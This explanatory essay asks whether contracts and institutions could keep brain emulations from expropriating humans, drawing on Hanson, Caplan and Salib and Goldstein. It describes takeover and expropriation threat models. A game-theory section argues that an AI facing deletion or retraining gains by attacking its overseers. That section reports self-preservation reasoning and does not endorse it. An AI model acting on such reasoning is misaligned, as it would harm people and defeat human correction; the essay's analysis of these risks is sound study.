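# Can Contracts and Institutions Keep a Society of Brain Emulations Aligned with Human Interests?

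## What brain emulations are and why their numbers and speed matter

A brain emulation, also called an "upload" or "em", is a software model of one particular human brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. Since the 1990s, writers, mostly economists, philosophers and contributors to internet forums, have produced a small literature on what would happen if somebody did, and whether biological humans could keep their lives, property and political standing alongside such minds. An emulation counts as aligned with human interests if it leaves those things intact, whatever it privately wants.

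### Porting a mind

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson compared brain emulation to porting software. A programmer can move an old program to a new kind of computer without understanding how the program works, but has to know the language it uses. For a brain, the language is the behaviour of small units, which may be synapses, cells or clusters of cells. If researchers had a good enough model of how each kind of unit changes as its neighbours act on it, they could take a brain apart, record every unit with its state and connections, and rebuild the whole in a computer. The emulation should respond to a given input much as the brain did, though its makers might still have no idea how it does mental arithmetic or why it dislikes a particular person.

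In Hanson's scenario, this happens before anybody can write a human-level mind from scratch. That order now looks doubtful. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, grant that progress on emulation is modest next to progress in deep learning, and that detailed emulations of human brains may be decades off if they come at all. They study emulations anyway, partly because automated research could bring them sooner.

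*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail. It calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation, and gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. If you ask the language model about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. The difference matters for law because a promise or a threat works on a mind through its actual motives, and only an emulation would have the motives of the original, the biological person whose brain was emulated.

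To make an emulation, researchers would record the activity of a living brain, map its wiring after death, and build a running model from the two. The 2026 map of a male fruit fly's nervous system shows what the mapping involves. According to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, a press release, the team cut the nervous system, which is the size of a poppy seed, into 66 pieces, scanned the surface of each, shaved off a layer about one ten-thousandth the width of a hair, and scanned again. Seven electron microscopes ran for a year. Software then joined the images and traced the neurons, and people corrected its mistakes. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). The resulting connectome, a record of which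 neurons connect to which and by how many synapses, contains 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections. The mapping destroys the brain. Hanson guessed that many of the first human emulations might come from cryonics patients, people already dead and frozen.

Running a connectome requires a model of how its neurons behave. The usual model has each neuron add up incoming signals and fire when the total passes a threshold, and it sets the strength of each connection by the number of synapses. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists some of what the wiring leaves out, such as the exact strength of a synapse, its delay and the electrical properties of the cell. Modellers have to guess these, take them from other experiments or fit them to data. The model also needs a real or virtual body. Hanson expected an emulation without one to go mad or attempt suicide.

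As of late 2026, researchers have got about as far as emulating part of a fly. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran the wiring of a female fly, 172,433 neurons, inside a simulated body without training it. The virtual fly reached 95 per cent of the odour sources in nine cluttered arenas, but only 18 per cent when the connections between neurons were shuffled. It could also learn to avoid a smell, though the learning was specific to that smell only after the researchers weakened one class of synapse. Its escape circuit stalled at a junction where a real fly has an electrical synapse that the map omits. Mineault, writing in September about a series of popular demonstrations with fly wiring, said "we have not uploaded flies". Human brains are much further away. The largest piece mapped down to the synapse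 is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the whole, and Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully checked neurons in it. Cost was long a major obstacle. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate of $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading of a single mouse brain, but newer software has sharply reduced the need for such checking. In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimated that full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish were three to eight years away, and that a human emulation was a few decades away.

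### Copies, speeds and saved states

Once a brain's state is stored as a file, a second machine can load it, creating an identical mind that diverges from the first as their experiences differ. The copy needs no childhood or schooling. In Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans*, Hanson suggests that training one emulation as a good lawyer would make it possible to have a billion good lawyers, limited only by money and the output of hardware factories. Most law is based on the assumption that a person exists only once and takes about two decades to raise. Copying disrupts every system that depends on counting people, most obviously voting. It also disrupts criminal law, because it is unclear who should go to prison when one copy commits a crime. Hanson's tentative answer, in a footnote, was to hold the whole copy family (all the emulations descended from one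 original) liable and let its members insure each other against the fines.

Emulations could also run at different speeds. The speed-up factor is the number of years an emulation experiences per calendar year. MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) gives Hanson's typical figure as 1,000. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, from about a million times slower than a human to about a million times faster. An employer could therefore run either one emulation at 1,000 times human speed or a thousand at human speed for about the same cost.

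At a thousand times human speed, an emulation experiences about two years and nine months of subjective time in a calendar day. A ninety-day notice period in a contract lasts nearly 250 subjective years, and a statute that takes a legislature eighteen months to pass takes 1,500. Interest of 5 per cent a calendar year comes to about 0.005 per cent per subjective year, so emulations would have little reason to save. Hanson gives an emulation a useful career of perhaps a subjective century, or some five weeks on the calendar, after which it retires to a slower speed. In AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest emulations is a ten-billionth of human speed, at which the whole history of the universe would feel like about a year.

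Hanson thinks emulations could afford to archive themselves at least every five subjective minutes, or about three times a second for an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human. If something destroyed the running mind, its owner could load the last save. Death would then mean losing only a few minutes of experience, so threatening it would be a weaker penalty. A restored mind would also not remember any promises it made after the save. But saved copies could be stolen. Hanson imagined pirates stealing a single copy of an emulation, then torturing millions of copies of it into slave labour in hidden parts of the network. This risk would give emulations their own reason to want courts and police.

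### Why wages fall

Hanson's 1994 argument about wages starts with a contract lawyer, already an emulation, who is indifferent to having more people like herself around. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. The lawyer would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson reasons that she should agree if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. Since the copy can earn a lawyer's pay, that depends on whether the pay covers some minimum standard of living. If it covers more than the minimum, she can agree even if the copy begins life in debt for its hardware. Lenders can therefore finance copying, which continues for as long as the wage exceeds the least that some willing lawyer will accept. Each copy adds a lawyer to the market and pushes the wage down. The floor is the subsistence wage, which just covers the hardware, energy and cooling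 an emulation needs to run.

A single emulation willing to copy itself can drive wages down to the lowest level it will accept, even if all the others refuse to make copies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 101 emulated contract lawyers, each earning $100,000 a year and costing $5,000 a year to run. Clients always spend a total of $10.1 million a year on them, split equally. A hundred of the lawyers refuse to make copies on any terms, but the last, Vera, thinks a copy's life is worth living at $6,000 a year. When she and her copies number 102, there are 202 lawyers and the wage has halved to $50,000. Suppose the hundred refusers find that wage insulting and leave the profession. The wage rises back to about $99,000, but copying continues until Vera and her copies number 1,683 and earn about $6,001 each.

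This depends on Vera's copies deciding separately. If they decided as a family, they would stop copying early, because in this market more lawyers only divide the same $10.1 million and add to the hardware bill. Hanson thought some families might centralise decisions about copying for this reason, but he assumed enough willing copiers that they could not conspire to hold wages up. He also allowed for other limits: early emulations would do badly at jobs that need an ordinary body, a family of near-identical minds may be poor at creative work, and a labour market takes time to absorb newcomers. These slow the fall in wages in some trades, but none of them seems likely to stop it in contract law.

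If a second lawyer, Tomas, is willing to be copied at a wage of $5,200, the wage falls to about that figure. Vera's line stops copying, and Tomas's copies replace its members as they retire. The typical lawyer now wants less than before, even though no individual lawyer was persuaded to want less. This is the selection half of the argument, and it applies to more than pay. Hanson expected the dominant values among emulations to become those of the few early ones willing to work for the lowest wages. He also expected lenders to speed this up by seeking such people out, since they make the safest borrowers. Selection would favour minds that don't mind being switched off when a venture fails. It would remove pleasures that don't earn back their cost, but it would not favour misery for its own sake, because a family of copies that skimps on the rest it needs to work well loses money.

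The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2016), thought Hanson had not followed his own logic far enough. Caplan argued that if employers copy only a tiny hand-picked sample of humanity, they would pick the most robot-like people, humble workaholics content to serve. Most of Hanson's detail about emulation society, which he gets by analogy with ordinary humans, would then be roughly backwards. The objection has force against the book, but it is consistent with the 1994 article, where lenders look for people whose values are "extreme and pliable". A population of Caplan's workaholics might be easier to live beside, though their pliability would also serve whoever gives the orders.

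### Why minds that begin human might need binding

Writers disagree about whether emulations would be aligned with human interests. One could argue that an emulation of a decent person is a decent person, and that decent people mostly respect the lives and property of others without a special treaty. The forum essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* partly agrees, describing an emulation as "aligned or mostly-aligned" in a sense. But it also describes a person in an extreme position, cut off from humanity and made very powerful by fast and self-modified thought. Other writers deny that emulations are aligned at all.

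Even the kinder view applies only to one mind on its first day. At a factor of 1,000, that mind passes the age of the oldest human in about six weeks, and nobody knows what a person is like at 500. Hanson thought emulations might go mad or lose the ability to learn after some hundreds or thousands of subjective years. Value drift, the gradual change in what a mind or a population wants, would have centuries of subjective time to occur within the first calendar year. Selection also replaces the population, so choosing the first hundred volunteers carefully guarantees little about the next billion minds. Members of a copy family may also be more loyal to each other than unrelated people are, to the point of self-sacrifice in what the researcher Carl Shulman calls a superorganism. In Hanson's forecast, humans all retire and live richly on what they own, while emulations work for pay that barely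 keeps them running, a disparity that Vera's 1,683 copies could notice even if they bore humans no malice.

People who want to protect humans in such a world can try to shape what emulations want. Bradley and Saad illustrate this with the story of Emma, an emulation that a fictional company builds from thousands of brain scans. The company stages situations that set her values against human interests, including fake escapes into the real world. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her parameters and tests her again. Saved states make this possible. One stage takes about ten million subjective years but just under two calendar years. Bradley and Saad use the story to argue that this treatment would gravely wrong a mind like hers. Hanson's argument about unprofitable pleasures also implies a practical difficulty. If loyalty to humans puts an emulation at any economic disadvantage,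 families without it will make more copies of themselves than families that have it.

A contract changes what an emulation gains by acting on its wants, without changing the wants themselves. Hanson gives the example of a lender who refuses credit to any emulation whose copy family includes a deliberate defaulter. Each copy's relatives then have a reason to keep it honest, and the family gains more from repaying than from absconding. The agreement is self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because they would lose more than they gained by breaking it. It holds only while the lender has something the family needs. A family rich enough to do without credit, or strong enough to seize the lender's assets, can ignore it.

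Institutions reach further than contracts because they bind people who never signed anything. They include property law, courts, taxes, copying limits, voting rules and police. They don't depend on any particular emulation being kind, which matters a great deal if selection is going to decide who the emulations are. But someone has to enforce them, and if a human police officer takes a day to answer a call, almost three years will have passed for the emulations. In 1994, Hanson advised letting emulations lend, trade and live among ordinary people under the institutions those people already use.

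## Treating emulations as equals under ordinary property law

Hanson's advice is, in effect, to have no special policy for emulations and let the same banks and courts serve everybody. He thought it unwise to send emulations to space or the seas, to tax them especially heavily, or to let people own them. He was responding to the worry that emulations might one day refuse to repay their loans and take everything by force.

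Hanson answered with the example of short people revolting and killing all the tall people. They might succeed if they could coordinate, but those who joined in would know that blond people might be next, with no clear end to the killing. Short people also have close friends who are tall. Hanson observed that violence is more common between groups that live apart, as when neighbouring nations go to war, ethnic minorities revolt against governments of another ethnicity, or slaves and segregated classes rebel. He concluded that the best way to keep the peace was to mix emulations into ordinary society as fully as possible.

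Short people hold back partly from fear of the precedent and partly from affection. Fear can restrain even a selfish mind, but affection requires the two groups to meet.

The forum essay *Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains this fear in more detail. It treats law as a standing commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is attacked. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to win over most of the group's power at once, and each person he approaches may report him. If he succeeds anyway, the robbers belong to a smaller group with a record of robbing minorities, which makes the next robbery easier to organise. Many potential robbers should therefore expect to become victims later. This deterrent can work even if the victims are weak and the potential robbers don't like them, but it fails if one mind, or a very few, can overpower everyone else.

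### Humans as retirees

In *Prefer law to values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that people should care more about sharing a law with future robots than about the robots' values. He thought the point had been missed both by his students, who wanted robots to be short, stupid and easily killed, and by experts at a workshop, who said robots must have the right values. If you had to leave your country, he reasoned, you would look for one where you could prosper without fear of theft or murder, and you wouldn't much care how its citizens answered a survey about values. Once robots can do every job far better than people, the choice is more like picking a country to retire in, where prices and safety still matter but your skills don't. Hanson's condition was that the robots use the same law among themselves as they use with humans. One commenter replied that such a law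 would also have to stop anybody from centralising power.

*The Age of Em* applies this to emulations. Humans start out owning everything the new economy grows from, and as a group they could keep much of it as land, shares, bonds and patents. They live on the income, away from the emulations' cities. Hanson calls this "a reasonable hope" in a passage that Econlib quotes. He argues that people today don't kill retirees and take their savings partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial system everyone relies on, and partly because they know some retirees. He admits the comparison is imperfect, since workers expect to grow old and emulations don't expect to become human. But emulations do retire, and retired emulations are vulnerable in much the same way as humans.

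Retirement also gives poor emulations something to lose if property law collapses. An emulation on a subsistence wage owns almost nothing, but even very small savings can pay for retirement at a slow speed. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives an example in which running an emulation at human speed costs $100 a year. Running it at a thousandth of that speed costs ten cents a year, which $10 in a bond paying 1 per cent covers indefinitely. An emulation with $10 in savings therefore has good reason to want bondholders paid.

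Emulations' temptation to rob humans depends on humans' share of total wealth. If humans hold 90 per cent, and emulations seize it and divide it in proportion to their existing wealth, every emulation with property becomes ten times richer. If humans hold 1 per cent, each gains only about 1 per cent, and even a small added risk of being robbed next outweighs that gain. *The Age of Em* predicts that humans' share of wealth will fall while the total they own rises fast. If so, humans are the most tempting target at the beginning, though emulations are also fewest then.

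### A year of monthly doubling

Hanson's working estimate is that the emulation economy would double every month, compared with about every 15 years for today's economy. In 1994 he argued that most people could end up better off if their wealth was spread across every kind of capital, including firms that lend to emulations, because their investment gains would more than make up for their lost wages.

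In an example with invented numbers, Ana has stopped working and has $100,000 in a fund invested across the whole economy. Ben has $6,000 in cash and a job that pays $4,000 a month. Each spends $3,000 a month, and food and housing prices stay constant. Ben's wage halves every month after the first as emulations learn his trade. Ana's fund grows by 80 per cent a month, a little slower than the economy because emulations own part of each new firm.

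| End of month | World output (start = 1) | Ana's fund | Ben's cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $100,000 | $6,000 |
| 2 | 4 | $316,000 | $6,000 |
| 4 | 16 | $1.01 million | $1,500 |
| 5 | 32 | $1.82 million | none |
| 12 | 4,096 | $111 million | none |

Ana ends the year with $111 million, although her share of the world's wealth has shrunk to a little over a quarter of what it was. Ben runs out of money in the fifth month, when the economy is more than sixteen times as rich as it was at the start. If he had put his $6,000 into Ana's fund on the first day, he would have finished with about $6 million.

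Property law protects Ana's money but doesn't help Ben, because nobody has taken anything from him. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, Hanson said that people without assets, insurance or some sharing arrangement would "starve", and that past societies had only sometimes made such arrangements. In 1994 he proposed letting people swap fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. He expected some people to neglect this and then demand that politicians rescue them, and his fallback was a tax on copies. Ben would have to make the swap early, because buyers will pay very little for a share of his wages once they see emulations coming. Hanson told MIT IDE that the transition could take as little as five years, so he advised preparing before there were clear signs of it.

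Caplan doesn't believe the economy would double every month. He pointed to bottlenecks such as zoning and natural resources, and said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled today's growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that the same reasoning would have ruled out the earlier jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. Caplan answered at Econlib that faster change means more bottlenecks to clear.

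Ana's retirement depends on who is right about growth. If growth only doubled, her fund would earn about $10,000 in the first year while she spent $36,000, and it would be empty in a little over three years. Slower growth would probably mean fewer emulations and a gentler fall in wages, which would help Ben and might let Ana go back to work. But a small shareholder can retire on Hanson's terms only if the boom arrives about as fast as wages disappear.

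### Whether the next victim can tell

The fear of being next depends on people not knowing where the robbery will stop, which the essay on law and uncaring AI identifies as the weak point. If a uniquely obvious line separates the victims from everybody else, the robbers can treat the robbery as a special case. The line also helps them to organise, since everyone on the stronger side can guess which side the others will take. The essay therefore recommends many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures, a lot of trade and friendship across the line, and above all no separate legal systems.

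Few lines are clearer than the one between minds that run on computers and minds that don't, and Hanson's forecast makes it clearer. In 1994 he wanted emulations to live and work among ordinary people. By 2016 he predicted that humans would be out of work and live far from the emulations' cities. To an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human, waiting one minute for a human's answer would feel like almost 17 hours. Some emulations would run at human speed to deal with humans, and they might make human friends, but most would probably never meet a human. Humans' protection would therefore depend almost entirely on emulations' fear of the precedent.

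A recent exchange about AI systems addresses that fear. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, who works at an AI company, builds on Hanson's 2009 post. He asks why the other forty-nine American states don't amend the constitution and divide up Alaska's roughly one trillion dollars of property, even though they could easily win the war. His main explanation is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards, so people would stop working and investing. He thinks fear of that outcome would also protect humans who do no work and live on what they own.

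In *48*, a podcast interview with Assadi, Filan (2026) objected that Alaskans are useful and humans would not be, so the useful could agree to exclude the useless and no one else. Assadi answered that today's useful minds will one day be obsolete but still hold the property they saved, which will put them in the same position as the humans. As Filan pointed out, this reply depends on progress continuing. It applies better to emulations than to most AI systems, because Hanson expects every emulation to become uncompetitive after a subjective century or two.

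Fear of collapse has a mixed record of preventing confiscation. It protects a minority only if the people planning the confiscation foresee the collapse. Assadi's main example is the Bolshevik confiscation of land and factories after 1917. Industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and Moscow and Petrograd lost nearly 60 per cent of their people. Lenin had expected to be running the greatest state in the world within six months. A world war and a civil war caused some of the decline, but even if confiscation caused most of it, the owners had already lost everything by the time the damage became clear.

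The removal of the Cherokees is worse for the argument. They had treaties with the American government and had taken up the settled farming it encouraged. Andrew Jackson's administration took their land anyway and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi points out that this also harmed Americans, since other tribes had less reason to trust their offers and the wars with them became harder to end. But the Americans who took the land could distinguish the Cherokees from themselves, and they left white farmers' land alone.

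Uganda's Asians may be the closest match to Hanson's retirees. They were a small minority who owned much of the country's commerce and used the same courts and banks as their neighbours. In 1972 Idi Amin gave most of them ninety days to leave, and his government took over their businesses. Sharing courts and banks with their neighbours did not protect them once Amin controlled those institutions.

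Some conquests were milder. Britain conquered India without confiscating all its property, and some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. Assadi's clearest example of a total taking that benefited the takers is Tasmania, where the colonists and the islanders shared no legal system. He guesses that the danger is greatest when a very powerful and sharply separate society suddenly meets a weaker one. Emulations would begin inside human society, with human memories, families and debts, which supports Hanson's view, but a five-year transition followed by life in separate cities weakens it.

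### Caplan's forty per cent

Caplan's most direct objection is based on the speed of emulations. If each generation of them had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance in each human year would be about 40 per cent, according to Econlib, because emulations live through millennia in that time. This figure implies about a hundred generations a year, since the chance of getting through a hundred generations without expropriation is 0.995^100, or about 0.61.

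The risk depends heavily on the length of a generation. At a speedup factor of 1,000, a year holds forty generations of 25 subjective years, and the risk is 18 per cent. If a generation is one of Hanson's century-long careers, a year holds ten, and the risk is 5 per cent. Caplan also assumes that each generation faces the same risk, however long the legal order has lasted, but an order that has lasted a thousand subjective years may be sturdier than a new one, and some of the emulations who run it may have been there from the start. The 0.5 per cent figure is itself invented. Even so, a risk too small to worry about over a human lifetime can become serious when a thousand subjective years fit into one calendar year.

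Hanson replied that Caplan had read him as offering more reassurance than he intended. He wrote that "a reasonable hope" is different from "don't worry", and that he could say little about what came after the first year or two. At Econlib, Caplan set aside the question of guarantees and asked, "Is my argument wrong? If so, why?" Hanson's later summary of the dispute, *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias, discussed growth, docility and slavery but not the calculation. He had given up the reassurance without offering a reason to think the risk was small.

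### Losing income without a robbery

Humans might also lose their income even if the courts kept working. *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, the risk researcher Seth Baum's review of the book in Scientific American, calls it too optimistic in expecting humans to go on living off their investments. Baum argues that very clever uploads "should figure out a way to take all the income", and that humans would then survive on welfare or die out. He doesn't say how uploads would do this, but management fees would be enough. Suppose the managers of Ana's fund take 1 per cent of it every subjective year. If they run 1,000 times as fast as humans, they take that fee a thousand times in a calendar year. Even if the fund doubled every month and Ana spent nothing, her $100,000 would shrink to about $17,700 by the end of the year.

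Caplan compared humans to shareholders, who are "ultimately in charge" even if they do little of the work. But in a comment under Caplan's review, Hanson asked a reader to consider how much control shareholders have over public companies today. A shareholder a thousand times slower than the managers would have less control than today's shareholders do.

Hanson's best defence here is his suggestion, in the book's *Introduction*, that the weak may be safe if they use the institutions that the strong use to keep peace among themselves. Monthly doubling comes to only about 0.8 per cent per subjective year, so a 1 per cent fee would take the whole return. Emulations with savings in the fund would notice in time, and the managers would have to cut the fee or lose their customers. Ana is therefore safest holding exactly what emulations hold. A special fund for humans would be more dangerous, because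 nobody fast enough to watch it would have any money in it. Sharing investments with emulations protects her from general fraud, but not from a rule that singles out human shareholders.

### Emulations as property

Hanson's proposal assumes that humans will grant emulations equal rights. Caplan expects most emulations to be slaves in effect, because most people won't see them as human and so the law won't either. At first, humans will decide whose brains to copy and what conditions the copies wake up to. Caplan argues that the only selfish reason to treat a worker better than a slave is not knowing how much the worker can do, and copying removes that uncertainty. An owner can run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives, record what they achieve, and threaten all the others with terrible pain if they do less. Caplan sees little danger of rebellion, since owners will have chosen docile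 people to copy. He calls this a great outcome because humans would be fabulously rich and safe, and he doubts that emulations would be conscious.

Hanson replied that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. He also argued that threats of pain seem to motivate only routine physical work, and that the most productive people alive today work for other reasons. Caplan countered that the research behind this claim covers workers who are free to quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who were not, produced a bomb quickly. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, criticised Hanson's short survey of the history of slavery as too quick and in places wrong.

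Hanson's economic reply is that at subsistence wages a slave costs about as much as a free worker, so there is little profit in owning one. That is true only after wages have fallen. An owner of Vera, the emulated lawyer, would have gained $95,000 a year from her at first, but only about $1,000 a year from each copy once copying had pushed the wage down. Owners would therefore have the most to gain from slavery in the months when humans were deciding what the law should be. Hanson's point about volunteers helps at that stage, though he conceded in his talk that volunteers could be surprised.

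Caplan's humans would also be less safe than he thinks. In a comment on his post, Peter McCluskey pointed out that an owner who checks on an emulation once a day leaves it alone for about three of its years, like a ship's crew on one of the longest voyages of past centuries. The owner would have to rely on fast emulations as overseers, and they would hold the real power. If the overseers proved not to be docile, the humans would face the segregated and resentful population that Hanson warned about in 1994. Assadi notes that slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate massacre, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the remaining French.

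### A promise for a year or two

Hanson expects the emulation era to last perhaps a year or two of calendar time, which would feel like millennia to typical emulations. He told MIT IDE that afterward "something else may happen, I know not what". In his talk, he said people should worry less about whether emulations will let them retire than about not knowing what comes next.

For an emulation in mid-career, a promise that holds for two calendar years lasts practically forever. Ana, if she is 40, may need the promise made to her to hold for another forty. If emulations run 1,000 times faster than humans, that is 40,000 subjective years for them, about four times as long as people have farmed. To have a 90 per cent chance of keeping her property throughout, she needs the risk of expropriation in each subjective century to stay below about one in 3,800.

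Slow retirees are the emulations who share Ana's outlook. One running at a thousandth of human speed would live through the entire two-year era in less than 18 subjective hours, and would care as much as Ana about what followed. *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (Hanson, 2016) names war and revolution among emulations as the main long-run danger to humans, and counts these retirees as allies in preventing them. But the retirees would have even less time to react than Ana. A Slate Star Codex scenario has a war destroying the data centre within what a retiree would experience as a couple of minutes. Their influence would have to come from what they own and from younger members of their copy families, who expect to join them in retirement.

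Hanson thinks the emulation era might end if ordinary robots come to do every job better than emulations can. Working emulations would then be in the position humans had been in, with savings but no labour worth buying. If they saw this coming, they would have a selfish reason to strengthen legal protection for the unemployable while they were still in charge. But the robots would have to honour that protection, and they would not have grown up living alongside emulations or humans.

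## Giving emulations contract rights so that trade pays better than attack

Hanson's case for ordinary property law relies on emulations that own something and are afraid of losing it. An emulation that is somebody's property has no such fear. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) study an AI system, rather than an emulation, in that position. They assume that it is about as capable as people are, can plan, and has somewhat different goals from its owner. The law lets the owner delete or retrain the system, and the owner will usually want to, because a replacement that shares 80 per cent of the owner's goals is worth more than a system that shares 40 per cent. The system can foresee this and resist. But the police, and eventually the army, would back the owner, so the system does best to disable everyone who might intervene, and humans who foresee that do best to attack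 first.

In the table below, the AI's payoff comes first in each cell. "Ignore" means leaving the other side alone. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

Each side gets more by attacking, whether the other side attacks (1,000 instead of 0) or not (5,000 instead of 3,000). Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty doesn't solve it, because no court would be left to enforce the treaty after a successful attack. Threats of punishment don't solve it either, because an AI that already expects to be deleted has nothing more to lose.

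A right not to be deleted may not be enough to keep an AI from fighting. Salib and Goldstein suppose that humans still exploit the AI but treat it less harshly, so that an obedient AI gets 1,500 instead of nothing and humans get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, which would get it 1,000. But if a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement works, because humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI obedient, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it. The AI also has reason to doubt that humans will keep their word, since everything it gains is a loss to them.

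### How trade changes the payoffs

An ordinary sale between strangers has the same structure as the war game. If the seller delivers first, the buyer can keep both the goods and the money. The buyer's payoff comes first here.

| No contract | Seller doesn't deliver | Seller delivers |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer doesn't pay** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **Buyer pays** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

If a contract is enforceable, the victim of cheating can sue. The court makes the cheater pay damages and some of the legal costs, which cuts the cheater's payoff from 5 to 2.

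| With a contract | Seller doesn't deliver | Seller delivers |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer doesn't pay** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Buyer pays** | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

When AIs have contract rights, humans and AIs both do best by keeping their bargains. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. It would also need property rights, or its owner could take what it earned. And it would need the right to sue people who damage it, or customers could threaten to destroy it to get better terms.

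A single sale is worth 3 and a successful attack 5,000, so one sale won't keep the peace. But an attack ends the game, while the two sides can go on trading. After 1,667 sales each has earned 5,001, and Salib and Goldstein arrive at this table:

| | Humans attack and end | Humans deliver |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks and ends** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AI pays** | 0, 5000 | >5000, >5000 |

Peace is now the best outcome for both sides, but it isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects to be attacked still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant these rights early, while AI systems are weak and humans could still keep all the value the systems produce. Giving up some of that value would show that humans intend to trade.

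They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, though, the two sides lived at the same speed, and neither could copy its workers.

### What carries over to emulations

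The model's starting position fits emulations well. Caplan expects the law to treat most of them as property, and an owner who disliked one could restore an earlier save or copy someone more docile. The model applies whether or not emulations are conscious. Emulations could also use contract rights from the first day, because the people they were scanned from had already signed leases and job contracts.

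The assumption that each side acts as one player fits emulations less well. Salib and Goldstein defend it for AI systems by arguing that copies with identical goals act as a single decision-maker if they can coordinate. That might be true of a close copy family, but not of emulations of several hundred different people who compete for the same jobs. Rivalry makes an attack on humans harder to organise, but it also weakens each group's incentive not to attack. If Tomas's copies are going to attack anyway, Vera's copies can't save their trade with humans by behaving well.

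Salib and Goldstein would also withhold some rights that emulations would want. They oppose rights to self-improvement and reproduction, which could quickly upset the balance of power, and comprehensive rights to privacy, which would make an AI's strength harder to judge. They accept that denying people such rights can be plainly wrong, but suggest that denying them to an AI might not wrong it if it doesn't care about privacy for its own sake. But an emulation would care about privacy as much as the person it was copied from. A ban on unsupervised copying would also slow the economic growth that Hanson expects to support humans.

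### How patient a trader has to be

Trade can sometimes keep people honest without a court. Suppose two parties trade repeatedly with no known last round, and each deals honestly until the other cheats, then cheats in every later round. Let T be the payoff from cheating an honest partner, R the payoff to each when both are honest, and P the payoff to each when both cheat. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a party gives now to a payoff one round later.

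Staying honest is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). Cheating brings T once and P in every later round, worth T + dP/(1 − d) in all. Honesty is at least as good when

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the sale without a contract, T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1, so d must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. At exactly 0.5, keeping the agreement and breaking it are both worth 6. An agreement that meets the condition is self-enforcing.

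A round here is the time between cheating and losing the partner's business. If a person discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, a payoff a year away counts for 95 per cent of the same payoff today, and one about 13.5 years away counts for half. The threat of losing a customer therefore keeps this person honest even if the customer takes 13 years to notice the fraud. An emulation with the same discount rate per subjective year, running 1,000 times faster, gets through 13.5 subjective years in just under five calendar days, which is still enough time for the victim to notice an unpaid bill. If the temptation T rises to 50, the victim has only about seven hours.

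Discounting is a bigger problem for the comparison with war. Salib and Goldstein leave it out of their count of 1,667 sales and say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more sales. But at a constant discount rate, even an endless series of sales has a limited present value, and if that value is less than 5,000, no number of sales is enough. They also treat the attacker's 5,000 as replacing everything it earned before. If the attacker keeps its past earnings, only future trade can deter it, and future trade is worth more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. To reach that threshold, the human in the example would need a sale about every four days, and the fast emulation would need one every six minutes, day and night.

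A whole population might make a sale every six minutes. But humans can make and sell only a limited amount in a year, and to outweigh the same prize from an attack, trade with them has to bring fast emulations 1,000 times as much per calendar year as it would have to bring people with the same patience.

### Courts, notice and prison

A penalty deters less the longer a court takes to impose it. The table uses the same 5 per cent rate for both parties and a speed-up factor of 1,000.

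| Delay before the penalty | Subjective time for the emulation | Weight to a human | Weight to the emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.7 years | almost 100% | 87% |
| 5 days | 13.7 years | 99.9% | 50% |
| 30 days | 82 years | 99.6% | 1.5% |
| 90 days | 246 years | 98.7% | 0.0003% |
| 1 year | 1,000 years | 95% | practically zero |

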